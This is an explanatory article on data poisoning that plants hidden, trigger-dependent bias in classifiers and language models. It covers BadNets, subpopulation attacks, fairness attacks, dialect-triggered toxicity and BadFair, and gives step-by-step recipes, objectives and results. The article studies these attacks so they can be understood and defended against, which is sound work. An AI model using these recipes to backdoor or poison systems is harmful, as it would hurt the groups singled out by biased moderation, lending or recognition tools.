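# Bias planted by data poisoning that appears only under trigger conditions

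## Background: poisoned data, triggers and the measurement of bias

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, so whoever changes the examples can change the model. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays dormant until the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a small pattern in an image, a topic, a date, or several of these together. If the dormant behaviour is unfair treatment of a group or a slanted account of a subject, the model can look accurate and fair in ordinary tests and still be biased whenever the trigger appears.

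### Three aims of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines poisoning as any attack on a learning algorithm during training. It traces the idea to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Poisoning attacks since then have had three aims, only one of which produces a hidden bias that appears only under certain conditions.

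The crudest poisoning attacks aim to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs until it is useless. In an early attack on spam filters, the poisoner put long runs of words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter learned to treat as spam, and the filter then blocked legitimate mail. Label flipping, or giving training examples the wrong labels, is simpler, but it can take a large share of the data to do much damage. Such attacks are easy to notice because, as NIST observes, the model's standard performance figures fall sharply.

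A poisoner may instead want to change a model's answers to a few chosen inputs and leave its other answers alone. This targeted poisoning needs no trigger, because the model gives the wrong answer to the chosen inputs without any change to them. The chosen inputs can also be a whole subpopulation, in which case the condition for a wrong answer is that the input belongs to that group.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, so that an input containing the trigger gets the answer the poisoner wanted, while an input without it (a clean input) gets the ordinary answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes label flipping, which degrades overall performance, from a backdoor, which causes targeted misbehaviour and preserves accuracy on clean inputs.

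### BadNets

NIST credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack, in *BadNets*. They imagined a user who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier and accepts it only if it reaches a required accuracy on a private set of test images. They defined the trigger broadly, as any "secret, attacker-chosen property" of the input. The private test images do not have that property, so a backdoored network can pass.

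Their first trial used handwritten digits. They copied a share of the training images, put a bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and added them to the training set. They built 90 networks with the single pixel as trigger, one for every way of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without poisoned data. On triggered images, the networks missed the poisoner's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. In a variant where the false label was always the next digit up, the attack still succeeded when triggered images made up only 10% of the training data.

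The better-known trial used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs. The triggers were pictures of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note, and the poisoned data labelled stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. All three poisoned networks, one for each trigger, misread more than 90% of the triggered stop signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

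These averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than the per-class figures do. In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the network trained without poisoned data, so a user who checked each class separately would have had reason to suspect a problem. An overall accuracy figure can hide a large loss in one category, including when the categories are groups of people.

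### Why a network learns a trigger

It may seem odd that a network trained to read traffic signs would pay any attention to a yellow square. The reason lies in what training optimises. The procedure looks for the weights Θ that minimise a sum of penalties over all the training examples:

Θ* = argmin over Θ of Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, zᵢ is its label, F_Θ(xᵢ) is the network's output and L is the penalty for a mismatch between output and label. No term in the sum depends on whether a feature is a good reason for the label. If every image with a yellow square is labeled "speed limit", detecting the square lowers the penalty as reliably as reading the sign does. The clean stop signs keep their true labels, so the network learns to read signs as well as to detect the square.

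Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in the digit networks appeared to do nothing except detect the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last layer that extracts visual features.

A trigger is a spurious correlation that somebody created on purpose. Ordinary datasets are full of accidental ones, and the network cannot distinguish between the two. Anyone who tries to clean the data faces the same difficulty. NIST cites a result that defenders cannot distinguish backdoors from naturally occurring features without making some further assumption about the attack.

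### Dataset bias and trigger bias on one scale

If that account is right, the bias a model learns from an unbalanced dataset should behave like the bias a poisoner plants. Wu, He and colleagues (2023) test this in *Backdoor for Debias*.

Researchers first tested whether a backdoor could be partial. They added a trigger to 5% of the training images in two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs of objects, and varied the share of those triggered images that they relabelled. The accuracy gap between clean and triggered images widened as that share rose, so a weaker correlation between the trigger and the new label produced a weaker backdoor.

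The main comparison used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each marked for 40 attributes such as "wavy hair" or "attractive". Many of these attributes are correlated with sex in the data, and a classifier trained on them leans on sex when it makes its predictions. Wu and colleagues built an artificial counterpart in three steps:

1. For a given attribute, they worked out what share of the people who had it were men (p%) and what share of the people who lacked it were men (q%).
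2. They put a red square on a random p% of the photographs with the attribute, and a blue square on the rest.
3. They put a red square on a random q% of the photographs without it, and again a blue square on the rest.

The red square now had the same statistical relation to the attribute as being male did, but they placed it without regard to whether the person was a man. They changed no labels. They repeated the procedure with youth in place of sex, which gave 67 classification tasks in total.

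To compare the two biases they used a measure from the fairness literature called equalized odds:

Odds gap = ½ (|TPR₀ − TPR₁| + |TNR₀ − TNR₁|)

TPR is the true positive rate, the share of photographs with the attribute that the classifier recognises as having it. TNR is the true negative rate, the share of photographs without the attribute that it recognises as lacking it. The subscripts stand for the two groups compared, women and men for the dataset's own bias and the two colours of square for the planted bias. Wu and colleagues plotted one bias against the other across the tasks and judged them "very similar", both on this measure and on one based on average accuracy.

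At test time, they then put the blue square on photographs of men and the red square on photographs of women, so that the planted bias opposed the original one. For the attribute "attractive", the gap between the sexes fell from 25.83 points to 2.79, and the average-accuracy measure rose slightly, from 75.92 to 77.95. The gap between young and old fell from 20.18 points to 4.69, with accuracy almost unchanged.

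The cancellation is probably the stronger evidence, since a planted bias could hardly offset a natural one so closely unless the network treated them in much the same way. But the experiment covers only faces and plainly visible squares, and every training photograph carried a square of one of the two colours, so the planted bias was never dormant. The experiment supports a common cause for planted and natural bias, but it does not show how well a planted bias can hide. That depends mostly on how rare the trigger is. Any test set of faces contains both men and women, so an auditor who compares them will find a bias that depends on sex, but the test set will not contain a trigger that the poisoner made up.

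### Two senses of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for two different things, and a poisoner can plant either.

Bias can mean a difference in error rates between groups. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) gives the example of a filter for toxic comments, which is biased in this sense if it lets through abuse aimed at Jewish people more often than abuse aimed at other groups. This bias is easy to check for because each comment has a correct label.

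The other kind of bias is a slant in what a model says about a topic. A language model that praises one political party and disparages another may make no identifiable error in any single sentence. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that target a property of the whole output, such as its sentiment or whether it contains an insult. Measuring the success of such an attack requires a function that scores each output for that property, and the measurement is only as good as the scoring.

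Language models also widen the choice of triggers. A trigger can be specific words or characters (a token trigger) or the subject of the input, however it is worded (a topic trigger). For example, Fendley and colleagues describe a poisoner who selects all the training examples that discuss political issues. A topic trigger doesn't require the poisoner to alter any input after the model's release, because users trigger the behaviour themselves when they ask about the subject.

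### Measuring a conditional bias

To study bias in the sense of unequal error rates, Xue and colleagues measure a model's behavior on clean and triggered inputs separately. They use "target group" for the group on which the poisoner wants the model to fail, and "non-target group" for everyone else. The target class is the label that the poisoner wants the model to give triggered inputs.

- CBias = |clean accuracy on the target group − clean accuracy on the non-target group|
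- PBias = |triggered accuracy on the target group − triggered accuracy on the non-target group|
- Attack success rate = the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the target class, counted separately for each group

CBias and PBias are in percentage points. An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a poisoned filter for toxic comments classifies 500 comments about each of two groups, all 1,000 comments are toxic, and the target class is "harmless".

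| | Target group | Non-target group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean inputs | 450 of 500 (90%) | 455 of 500 (91%) | CBias: 1 point |
| Correct on triggered inputs | 150 of 500 (30%) | 445 of 500 (89%) | PBias: 59 points |
| Triggered inputs labelled "harmless" | 350 of 500 (70%) | 55 of 500 (11%) | |

An auditor with only the clean comments sees a difference of five comments, or one point. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points at this sample size, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap of 59 points is far too large to be chance, but nobody can compute PBias without the trigger.

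In this example, accuracy and attack success add up to 100% because all the test comments are toxic, so every wrong answer is the one the poisoner wanted. In a mixed test set, the two figures need not add up to 100%, because a harmless comment that the filter labels "harmless" counts both as correct and as a success for the poisoner.

PBias also does not measure how much damage a trigger does overall. A backdoor that made the filter fail equally often for both groups would have a very high attack success rate and a PBias near zero. The original BadNets recipe does not distinguish between groups, and an attacker needs to do extra work to create a trigger that makes a classifier fail for one group in particular.

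### Who the poisoner is, and whom the behaviour surprises

Poisoners differ in how much of the training they control, and the weaker kind only contributes data. Xue and colleagues assume an attacker who knows part of a dataset and can tamper with a small portion of it, but does not know the model's design and cannot influence its training. Their example is a public collection of two million comments that companies may download to build moderation tools. If someone else assigns the labels, a contributor may not control those either. Attacks without control of the labels are possible, though NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned samples.

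The stronger kind of attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model, either to a paying client or through a public repository. This attacker can poison the data, change the training settings or write the weights directly. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "data poisoning" if it modifies only the data and "model poisoning" if it modifies the training procedure. The two overlap in some published work. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors through the training data, but in some of the digit trials they had to adjust training settings to get the network to learn properly, which someone who only contributed data could not have done. Fendley and colleagues add that many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows how the victim will train the model.

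The distinction also affects what a defender can inspect. A developer can search the dataset for a contributor's poisoned examples, but someone who downloads a finished model may have only the weights.

With either kind of poisoner, the planted behaviour is unpredictable to the user, who sees a reliable model suddenly fail, and to the auditor, whose tests gave no warning. The poisoner can usually predict it, having chosen both the trigger and the response. In one traffic-sign trial, a partial exception, Gu and colleagues gave triggered signs a randomly chosen wrong label. The network's accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%, while a network trained on clean data still read 82.0% of the same stickered signs correctly. The poisoner knew that the network would fail but had not chosen which wrong answer it would give. More recent experiments with language models have produced conditional behaviour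 that the poisoner never specified.

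## Poisoning in which group membership is itself the condition

The simplest conditional bias needs no trigger, because the model fails whenever an input belongs to a chosen group. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave this attack its name and two measures of success:

- Target damage = the poisoned model's error rate on the group − a clean model's error rate on the group
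- Collateral damage = the same difference for all inputs outside the group

The poisoner wants high target damage and collateral damage close to zero. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the poisoner can only contribute data and cannot see the rest of the training set or the model's weights. The poisoner does have a separate dataset from the same source, enough computing power to train a similar model and, in most of the experiments, knowledge of the network's design.

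### How the attack works

1. The poisoner chooses a group. If the data carry annotations such as race, sex or age, a combination of these defines it. Otherwise the poisoner trains a network on the separate dataset, records the values in its last layer for each example, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the examples into 100 clusters. Examples with similar internal values are ones that the network treats alike.
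2. The poisoner takes examples of the group from the separate dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and gets them into the training set. Their number is a multiple α of the group's size, so α = 1 means one mislabelled example for every genuine member.
3. The developer trains on the mixture.
4. To evaluate the attack, researchers measure both kinds of damage on test examples that played no part in training.

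The damage stays mostly inside the group because the false labels conflict with true ones only there. This works if the network can treat the group separately from its neighbours, so the choice of group matters as much as the false labels.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defence for learners that give each group the most common label among its own training examples. If *n* examples are divided into *k* groups, the smallest group has at most *n/k* members. When a poisoner adds a copy of each member with the opposite label, both labels are equally common in that group, and no algorithm that looks only at the data can tell which labels are original, though a person with a carefully annotated test set could. Real networks only partly fit the proof's assumption about learners. In the experiments, no group fell to zero accuracy, even with two false labels for every true one.

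### The first results

The two best-known figures from the 2020 experiments come from image classifiers with 134 million weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 126 poisoned points produced what the paper's introduction calls a classification error of 74% on one cluster. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the network classified by gender, 29 poisoned points raised the error on one cluster by 50%.

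The results tables list both figures as target damage, so they are rises in percentage points over a clean model. The clean models classified 86.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 96.3% of UTKFace test images correctly. The poison made up only about 0.5% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for UTKFace, but the attacked group had roughly one false example for every true one. Both figures are for the worst-hit of 100 clusters. The UTKFace figure is probably based on very few people, since a cluster with 29 training images would have only about 25 in the test set. Across the ten worst-hit clusters, at α = 1, the average damage was 51.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.9 on UTKFace. Average collateral damage for the five worst-hit clusters was 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on UTKFace.

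The attack harmed groups defined by annotation less, but their results are easier to interpret as unfairness. In UCI Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2. On UTKFace, accuracy for people aged 60 and over whom the dataset classes as Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was 40 points at all three attack strengths, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of such people. The face classifier received only pixels, so it could not have failed on this group in particular unless its internal features already distinguished people by age and ethnicity, which it was not trained to predict.

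Clusters were easier to damage than annotated groups, but the poisoner needs to know the developer's network architecture to find the most vulnerable ones. When Jagielski and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different architecture, average damage for the five worst-hit clusters fell by about three-quarters, from 61.6 points to 15.7.

### Why some groups are easier to damage

The same poisoning method can ruin a model's accuracy for one group and barely affect another. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied why in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, using linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They defined the difficulty of an attack as the smallest number of poisoned points that made the model misclassify at least half the group, divided by the number of clean training points. They attacked 12,317 groups in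 artificial datasets and 2,736 in the UCI Adult dataset, where they defined each group by up to three characteristics.

The difficulty of poisoning varied widely even between similar groups. Two of the Adult groups consisted of women in clerical jobs and were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. They differed only in their recorded relationship status, which was "Not In Family" for one and "Unmarried" for the other. The first required poison equal to 7% of the training set (roughly 1,100 points), and the second only 2% (roughly 300).

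Rose and colleagues found that a group tended to be harder to attack when misclassifying it would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data more. To measure this, they generated models that misclassified at least half the group, picked the one that otherwise fitted the clean data best, and compared its loss on the clean data with the clean model's loss. Attacks tended to be easier when the difference was small. Geometrically, the boundary could then move across the group without running into many other correctly labelled points that would push it back. Difficulty did not correlate strongly with the group's size or with the clean model's accuracy or loss on the group.

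This explanation is useful, but it doesn't give an auditor a list of vulnerable demographics. Rose and colleagues also tested an easily read property, the share of people with the same characteristics who earn over $50,000. Among some groups of similar size, those with a higher share were easier to attack, but vulnerability still varied a lot between groups with nearly equal shares. All of these attacks made the model misclassify low earners as high earners, whereas a poisoner who wanted a lender to refuse people credit would need the opposite error.

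### Larger models

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments to see whether bigger models are more vulnerable. They flipped the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so α = 2 meant that two-thirds of the group had false labels. At that strength, target damage in the largest model was, in relative terms, 89% higher than in the smallest on UCI Adult, 45% higher on CivilComments (online comments marked as toxic or not) and 22% higher on the CelebA faces.

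Model size made the most difference for medium-sized groups. CivilComments, for example, contains 314 non-toxic training comments that mention Buddhists. Poisoning them lowered accuracy on such comments by 2 points for BERT Tiny, the smallest language classifier, and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large network can learn a separate rule for a few hundred comments, even a false one, while a small network has to apply the same rules to them as to other comments, whose correct labels keep those rules from changing.

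The smallest groups were hard to poison at any model size, with average damage of 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. This seems to conflict with the heavy damage to a cluster of 29 faces in the 2020 experiments. The results probably differ because Jagielski and colleagues took their clusters from a network's representation, whereas Gupta and colleagues used human annotations. A network may not represent the few people who share an annotation as a group. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that smaller minorities are easier to harm.

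### Poisoning against measures of fairness

The attacks described so far raise a group's error rate, but a poisoner may care more about its selection rate, the share of the group that gets the job or the loan. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) targets disparate impact, which is the selection rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, this ratio should be at least 0.8. A model that selects 30% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the advantaged group has a ratio of 0.6.

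The poisoner solves one optimisation problem wrapped around another:

max over x_c of [ Σ_{k∈U} ℓ(x_k, +1, θ\*) + λ Σ_{j∈P} ℓ(x_j, −1, θ\*) ], where θ\* = argmin over θ of 𝓛(D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, θ)

Here x_c is the poisoned example, y_c its label and D the clean training data. U and P are sets of validation examples from the disadvantaged and the advantaged group, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and λ balances the two groups if their sizes differ. The part after "where" is ordinary training, in which the developer finds the weights θ\* that minimise the training loss 𝓛 on the poisoned data. The part before it measures the trained model's penalty on an imaginary task of accepting everyone in U (+1) and refusing everyone in P (−1). The poisoner maximises this penalty, which pushes the model towards the opposite, refusing the disadvantaged group and accepting the advantaged one.

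Solans and colleagues flip the label of a real example, then change its features in small steps that raise the attack's objective, keeping them within the range of the genuine data. They tested the attack on artificial data and on records of more than 6,000 people from a dataset for predicting criminal reoffending. They report that it worked whether the poisoner had full knowledge of the target model or trained a substitute for it, without a large effect on overall accuracy.

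*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) adds two attacks and compares them with this one on three real datasets. One of the new attacks lets a poisoner adjust the trade-off between unfairness and accuracy, so they could accept a smaller disparity in return for higher accuracy.

Some developers train classifiers under an explicit fairness constraint, such as equalized odds. Rose and colleagues note that Chang and colleagues (2020) poisoned such classifiers. The formula above includes no fairness constraint, but adding one may offer little protection if the developer checks it against training data that the poisoner has altered.

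Optimising each poisoned example helps mainly on small models. Jagielski and colleagues tried a related method on a face classifier in which they trained only the last layer. At α = 1, it did 38.6 points of damage on average, compared with 8.4 for plain label flipping, but each attack took about 5.4 hours. The method was too slow to run on the full network, where a faster approximation did less damage than label flipping.

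### Dialect as the condition in language models

A user's race is usually not an explicit input to a language model, but the user's way of writing can serve as a proxy for it. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as the trigger condition. They had GPT-4o write prompts in AAVE paired with toxic answers, each built around one of ten stereotypes about Black Americans. They mixed these pairs with ordinary instructions and answers from the public dataset Dolly-15k, then fine-tuned four models on the mixture: Llama 3.2 (1 billion and 3 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

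They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English, and scored the answers with Detoxify, an automatic classifier of toxic language. The scores appear to run from 0 to 100. Each cell below lists the AAVE figure first, then the Standard American English figure.

| Clean data used | Poisoned examples (rate) | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
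| About 4,000 | None | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| About 4,000 | 4 (0.1%) | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 5.5 / 1.1 |
| About 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 10.8 / 9.5 |
| About 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 14.5 / 4.9 |
| 15,000 | 50 (0.33%) | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 10.1 / 4.3 |
| 15,000 | 100 (0.66%) | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 12.2 / 6.3 |
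| 15,000 | 200 (1.31%) | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 24.1 / 1.9 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

AAVE prompts drew more toxic answers than Standard English ones in 21 of the 24 poisoned runs. The widest gap was nearly 59 points, in Llama 1B with 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones. But the AAVE score was also higher in all four unpoisoned models, though only slightly in three of them. The Standard English score sometimes rose with poisoning too, reaching 11.5 in Llama 1B and 9.5 in Mistral.

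The results table in Abbas and colleagues' paper doesn't support their conclusion that larger models are more susceptible. Llama 3B scored higher than Llama 1B on AAVE prompts in three of the six poisoned conditions and lower in the other three. In four of the six, Llama 3B scored below its own unpoisoned figure. For Llama 1B, the same number of poisoned examples did far more harm among 15,000 clean examples than among 4,000, although the extra clean examples should have diluted their effect. Abbas and colleagues don't report error bars or the number of test prompts, so chance may account for much of this. Qwen also sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its measured toxicity.

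Detoxify mostly catches offensive wording, so Abbas and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each answer to an AAVE prompt reflected one of the ten stereotypes. At the 5% poisoning rate, it found a stereotype in 72% of Llama 3B's answers. The share ranged from 32% to 42% for Qwen and from 34% to 50% for Mistral, and didn't clearly rise as the poison increased. The tables give no share for the unpoisoned versions of Qwen and Mistral, so they don't show how much of the stereotyping came from the poison.

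The poisoned models also produced racial slurs in response to prompts that the clean Llama models had refused, although the poisoned data contained none. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to weakened safeguards. They also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards, so the poison may not be the only cause.

### What a breakdown by group reveals

The main weakness of this kind of poisoning is that ordinary test data contain members of the group, so all the damage shows up in CBias, the accuracy gap on clean inputs. When the condition is a dialect, the equivalent check is to send the same prompts in both varieties of English.

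The damage would barely change overall accuracy. If a group makes up 0.5% of the test data and its accuracy falls by 74 points, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.4 points. Developers also cannot rely on automatic filters to remove the poison beforehand, because the filters that Jagielski and colleagues tried helped in some cases and made the damage worse in others.

The auditor still has to pick the right group. Rose and colleagues obtained 4,338 groups from a single census dataset by combining up to three characteristics, and many such groups are too small for a reliable estimate. A poisoner who works with clusters doesn't have to follow demographic categories. One of the UTKFace clusters consisted mostly of bearded men and men with darker skin, and a breakdown by race or by sex alone would average the cluster's errors with those of many unaffected people.

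A gap also does not prove that anyone tampered with the data. In 1,602 of those 4,338 census groups, the model that Rose and colleagues trained on clean data already misclassified at least half of the low earners. A poisoner might accept a bias that looks like an ordinary flaw, but a developer who finds the gap can correct it without knowing its cause. To hide the bias from a competent breakdown of results by group, a poisoner also needs a trigger, such as the one in Xue and colleagues' BadFair.

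## Triggers that make a classifier fail one group

An ordinary backdoor works on every group alike, so a trigger does not by itself make a model unfair. Xue and colleagues measured this with RIPPLES, an existing attack that inserts rare words into training sentences from all groups and changes their labels. They attacked RoBERTa, a language classifier, on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments marked as toxic or harmless. The target group was comments about Jewish people and the target class was "harmless". With the trigger present, the poisoned model labelled 98.1% of the comments about Jewish people "harmless", and 97.9% of the others. PBias was only 0.42 points. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) got the same result in *TrojFair* with photographs of faces, where an ordinary backdoor succeeded on 99.9% of the women and 99.7% of the men.

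Someone who chooses which inputs carry the trigger could discriminate with an ordinary backdoor by adding the trigger only to one group's inputs. But if the trigger gets into everybody's inputs, as a mark on a camera lens would, the backdoor itself has to distinguish between groups. This kind of backdoor is also harder to find, since existing detectors missed most of the models in which Xue and colleagues had planted one.

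### What the poisoner tries to maximise

Xue and colleagues define three objectives for their attack, BadFair. Each is a share of inputs that the poisoner wants to make as large as possible:

- Utility = (1/|D|) Σ over D of 1[f(x) = y]
- Effectiveness = (1/|G_t|) Σ over G_t of 1[f(x ⊕ τ) = y_t]
- Discrimination = (1/|G_nt|) Σ over G_nt of 1[f(x ⊕ τ) = y]

Here f is the poisoned model, x an input, y its correct label and y_t the target class. The expression x ⊕ τ means the input with the trigger τ added, and 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. D is the whole dataset, G_t the target group and G_nt everyone else. Utility is accuracy on clean inputs, and effectiveness is the attack success rate on the target group. Discrimination is accuracy on triggered inputs from everyone else, which the poisoner wants to preserve.

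None of the three objectives directly requires a small CBias, since heavy errors on a small group barely lower utility. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) includes a negligible gap on clean inputs in its definition of a fairness backdoor, but its basic training loss has no term for the gap either. CBias probably stays low because most of the target group's training examples are clean and keep their correct labels. At a poisoning rate of 15%, there are 85 clean examples for every 15 poisoned ones.

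### How BadFair works

1. The poisoner takes a share γ of the target group's training examples, adds the trigger to them and labels them all with the target class. These replace the originals.
2. The poisoner takes the same share of everyone else's examples and adds the same trigger, but leaves the correct labels in place. Xue and colleagues call this "anti-poisoning".
3. The poisoner replaces the hand-made trigger with an optimised one. Since the developer's model is out of reach, the poisoner trains a substitute on the poisoned data and looks for a trigger that works well on it.

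The optimisation has this objective:

min over τ of (L₁ + λL₂), where
L₁ = Σ over triggered target-group examples of L(f(x ⊕ τ, w), y_t)
L₂ = Σ over triggered non-target examples of L(f(x ⊕ τ, w), y)

L is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and w is the substitute model's trained weights. L₁ is large when the model fails to assign triggered inputs from the target group to the target class, L₂ is large when it misclassifies triggered inputs from other groups, and λ balances the two.

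Both teams measured the effect of each addition. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and PBias in points for RoBERTa on the Jigsaw comments and for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the faces.

| Poisoned data | Comments: target group | Comments: others | Comments: PBias | Faces: target group | Faces: others | Faces: PBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled examples from all groups | 98.1 | 97.9 | 0.42 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0.95 |
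| Relabelled examples from the target group only | 97.6 | 97.4 | 1.50 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 1.22 |
| The same, plus correctly labelled examples from other groups | 79.5 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 90.4 | 35.3 | 38.7 |
| The same, with an optimised trigger | 91.1 | 21.8 | 45.5 | 97.1 | 22.1 | 49.6 |

Relabelling only examples from the target group does almost nothing to confine the backdoor to that group. The model responds to the trigger on everyone, even though it saw the trigger only on that group during training. Zheng and colleagues think this explains the modest results of an earlier attack, *Un-Fair Trojan* (2022), which used a backdoor to undermine fairness in federated learning, where many participants each train a copy of a model and pool the results. They report that its effect on image recognition stayed below 27%, even though the attacker could replace the shared model.

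The correctly labelled examples make the backdoor selective but also weaker. On the comments, the attack's success rate on the target group fell by 18 points, which Xue and colleagues attribute to a weaker association between the trigger and the target class. Optimising the trigger recovered about two-thirds of that loss without raising the success rate on other groups.

In the last row, the two success rates on comments differ by 69.3 points, while PBias is only 45.5. This is probably because the test set includes harmless comments, for which the poisoner's label is also correct.

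### What the poisoned examples teach the model

To see why the correctly labelled examples matter so much, suppose the training data contain 100 triggered comments about the target group, all labelled "harmless". On their own, these comments all fit the rule "trigger means harmless". A network that also took account of the group would fit them no better, so training on them alone would not favour using that information.

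The example also includes 100 correctly labeled triggered comments about other groups and 100 clean comments about the target group. Half of the comments in each set are toxic.

| Training examples | Labelled "harmless" | Labelled "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, with trigger | 100 | 0 |
| Other groups, with trigger | 50 | 50 |
| Target group, no trigger | 50 | 50 |

Of the 200 comments with the trigger, 150 are labelled "harmless", so the trigger alone predicts that label 75% of the time. The group alone is equally predictive, also with 150 out of 200. All 100 comments with both the trigger and the group are labelled "harmless". To fit all the data, the network has to learn this combination and still use the content to classify every other comment.

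The balance of labels affects how much the network can improve its accuracy by learning to recognize the group. If 90 of the 100 triggered comments about other groups were harmless, predicting the label from the trigger alone would be right 190 times out of 200, or 95% of the time, which would leave much less room for improvement.

The network also has to infer the group from the text or image, because the group isn't labeled separately. This is easy if the group is "comments that mention Jewish people", and harder if the input contains little evidence of membership.

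A network can represent such a combination with a simple sum. For example, a classifier might give each comment a score and label it toxic if the score is above zero. Suppose a plainly toxic comment scores 10, the trigger subtracts 8, and a mention of the target group subtracts 3. The comment still scores 2 with the trigger alone and 7 with the mention alone, but −1 with both. On a milder toxic comment that starts at 6, the trigger alone would push the score below zero, so a backdoor built this way would also make the classifier miss some toxic comments about other groups.

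### Results on text

Xue and colleagues tested BadFair on three datasets and averaged each result over five runs. Besides Jigsaw, they used Twitter-EEC and AgNews. In Twitter-EEC, the target group was sentences about women and the target class was "negative" sentiment. In AgNews, the target group was news about Asia and the target class was "sports". The models were RoBERTa, the similar XLNet, and Meta's much larger Llama-3-8B. In the columns with two figures, the first is for a model trained without poisoned data.

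| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Gap on clean inputs | Success, target group (%) | Success, others (%) | PBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 89.3 / 88.4 | 2.67 / 3.15 | 91.1 | 21.8 | 45.5 |
| Jigsaw | XLNet | 91.0 / 89.5 | 2.11 / 3.09 | 92.3 | 19.7 | 46.3 |
| Jigsaw | Llama-3-8B | 91.5 / 91.2 | 1.97 / 2.11 | 95.6 | 22.0 | 42.8 |
| Twitter-EEC | RoBERTa | 86.9 / 85.7 | 3.18 / 4.02 | 78.4 | 27.1 | 49.1 |
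| Twitter-EEC | XLNet | 89.2 / 88.9 | 2.25 / 2.41 | 80.3 | 26.8 | 51.3 |
| Twitter-EEC | Llama-3-8B | 90.7 / 89.3 | 2.06 / 2.38 | 84.1 | 24.3 | 55.9 |
| AgNews | RoBERTa | 89.8 / 87.2 | 0.51 / 1.21 | 95.5 | 13.6 | 78.6 |
| AgNews | XLNet | 90.6 / 89.9 | 0.22 / 0.93 | 94.7 | 11.5 | 79.3 |
| AgNews | Llama-3-8B | 90.7 / 90.1 | 0.32 / 0.88 | 95.3 | 9.2 | 76.5 |

The gap on clean inputs grew in all nine cases, but never by more than one point. Xue and colleagues write that every PBias is above 45.5, which is wrong for Llama on Jigsaw and nearly true for RoBERTa and XLNet, whose lowest value is exactly 45.5. Their averages, an 88.7% success rate and a 1.2-point loss of accuracy, also match the table only without Llama. They probably wrote those passages before they added the Llama results, and the difference is too small to affect their conclusions.

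In the Llama experiments, Xue and colleagues froze most of the network and trained only the classification head, the last part, which turns internal features into a label. The frozen layers must already have encoded both the trigger and the group, so the head only had to learn how to combine them. Freezing most of a large model to save computing power therefore gives a developer little protection against this kind of poisoning.

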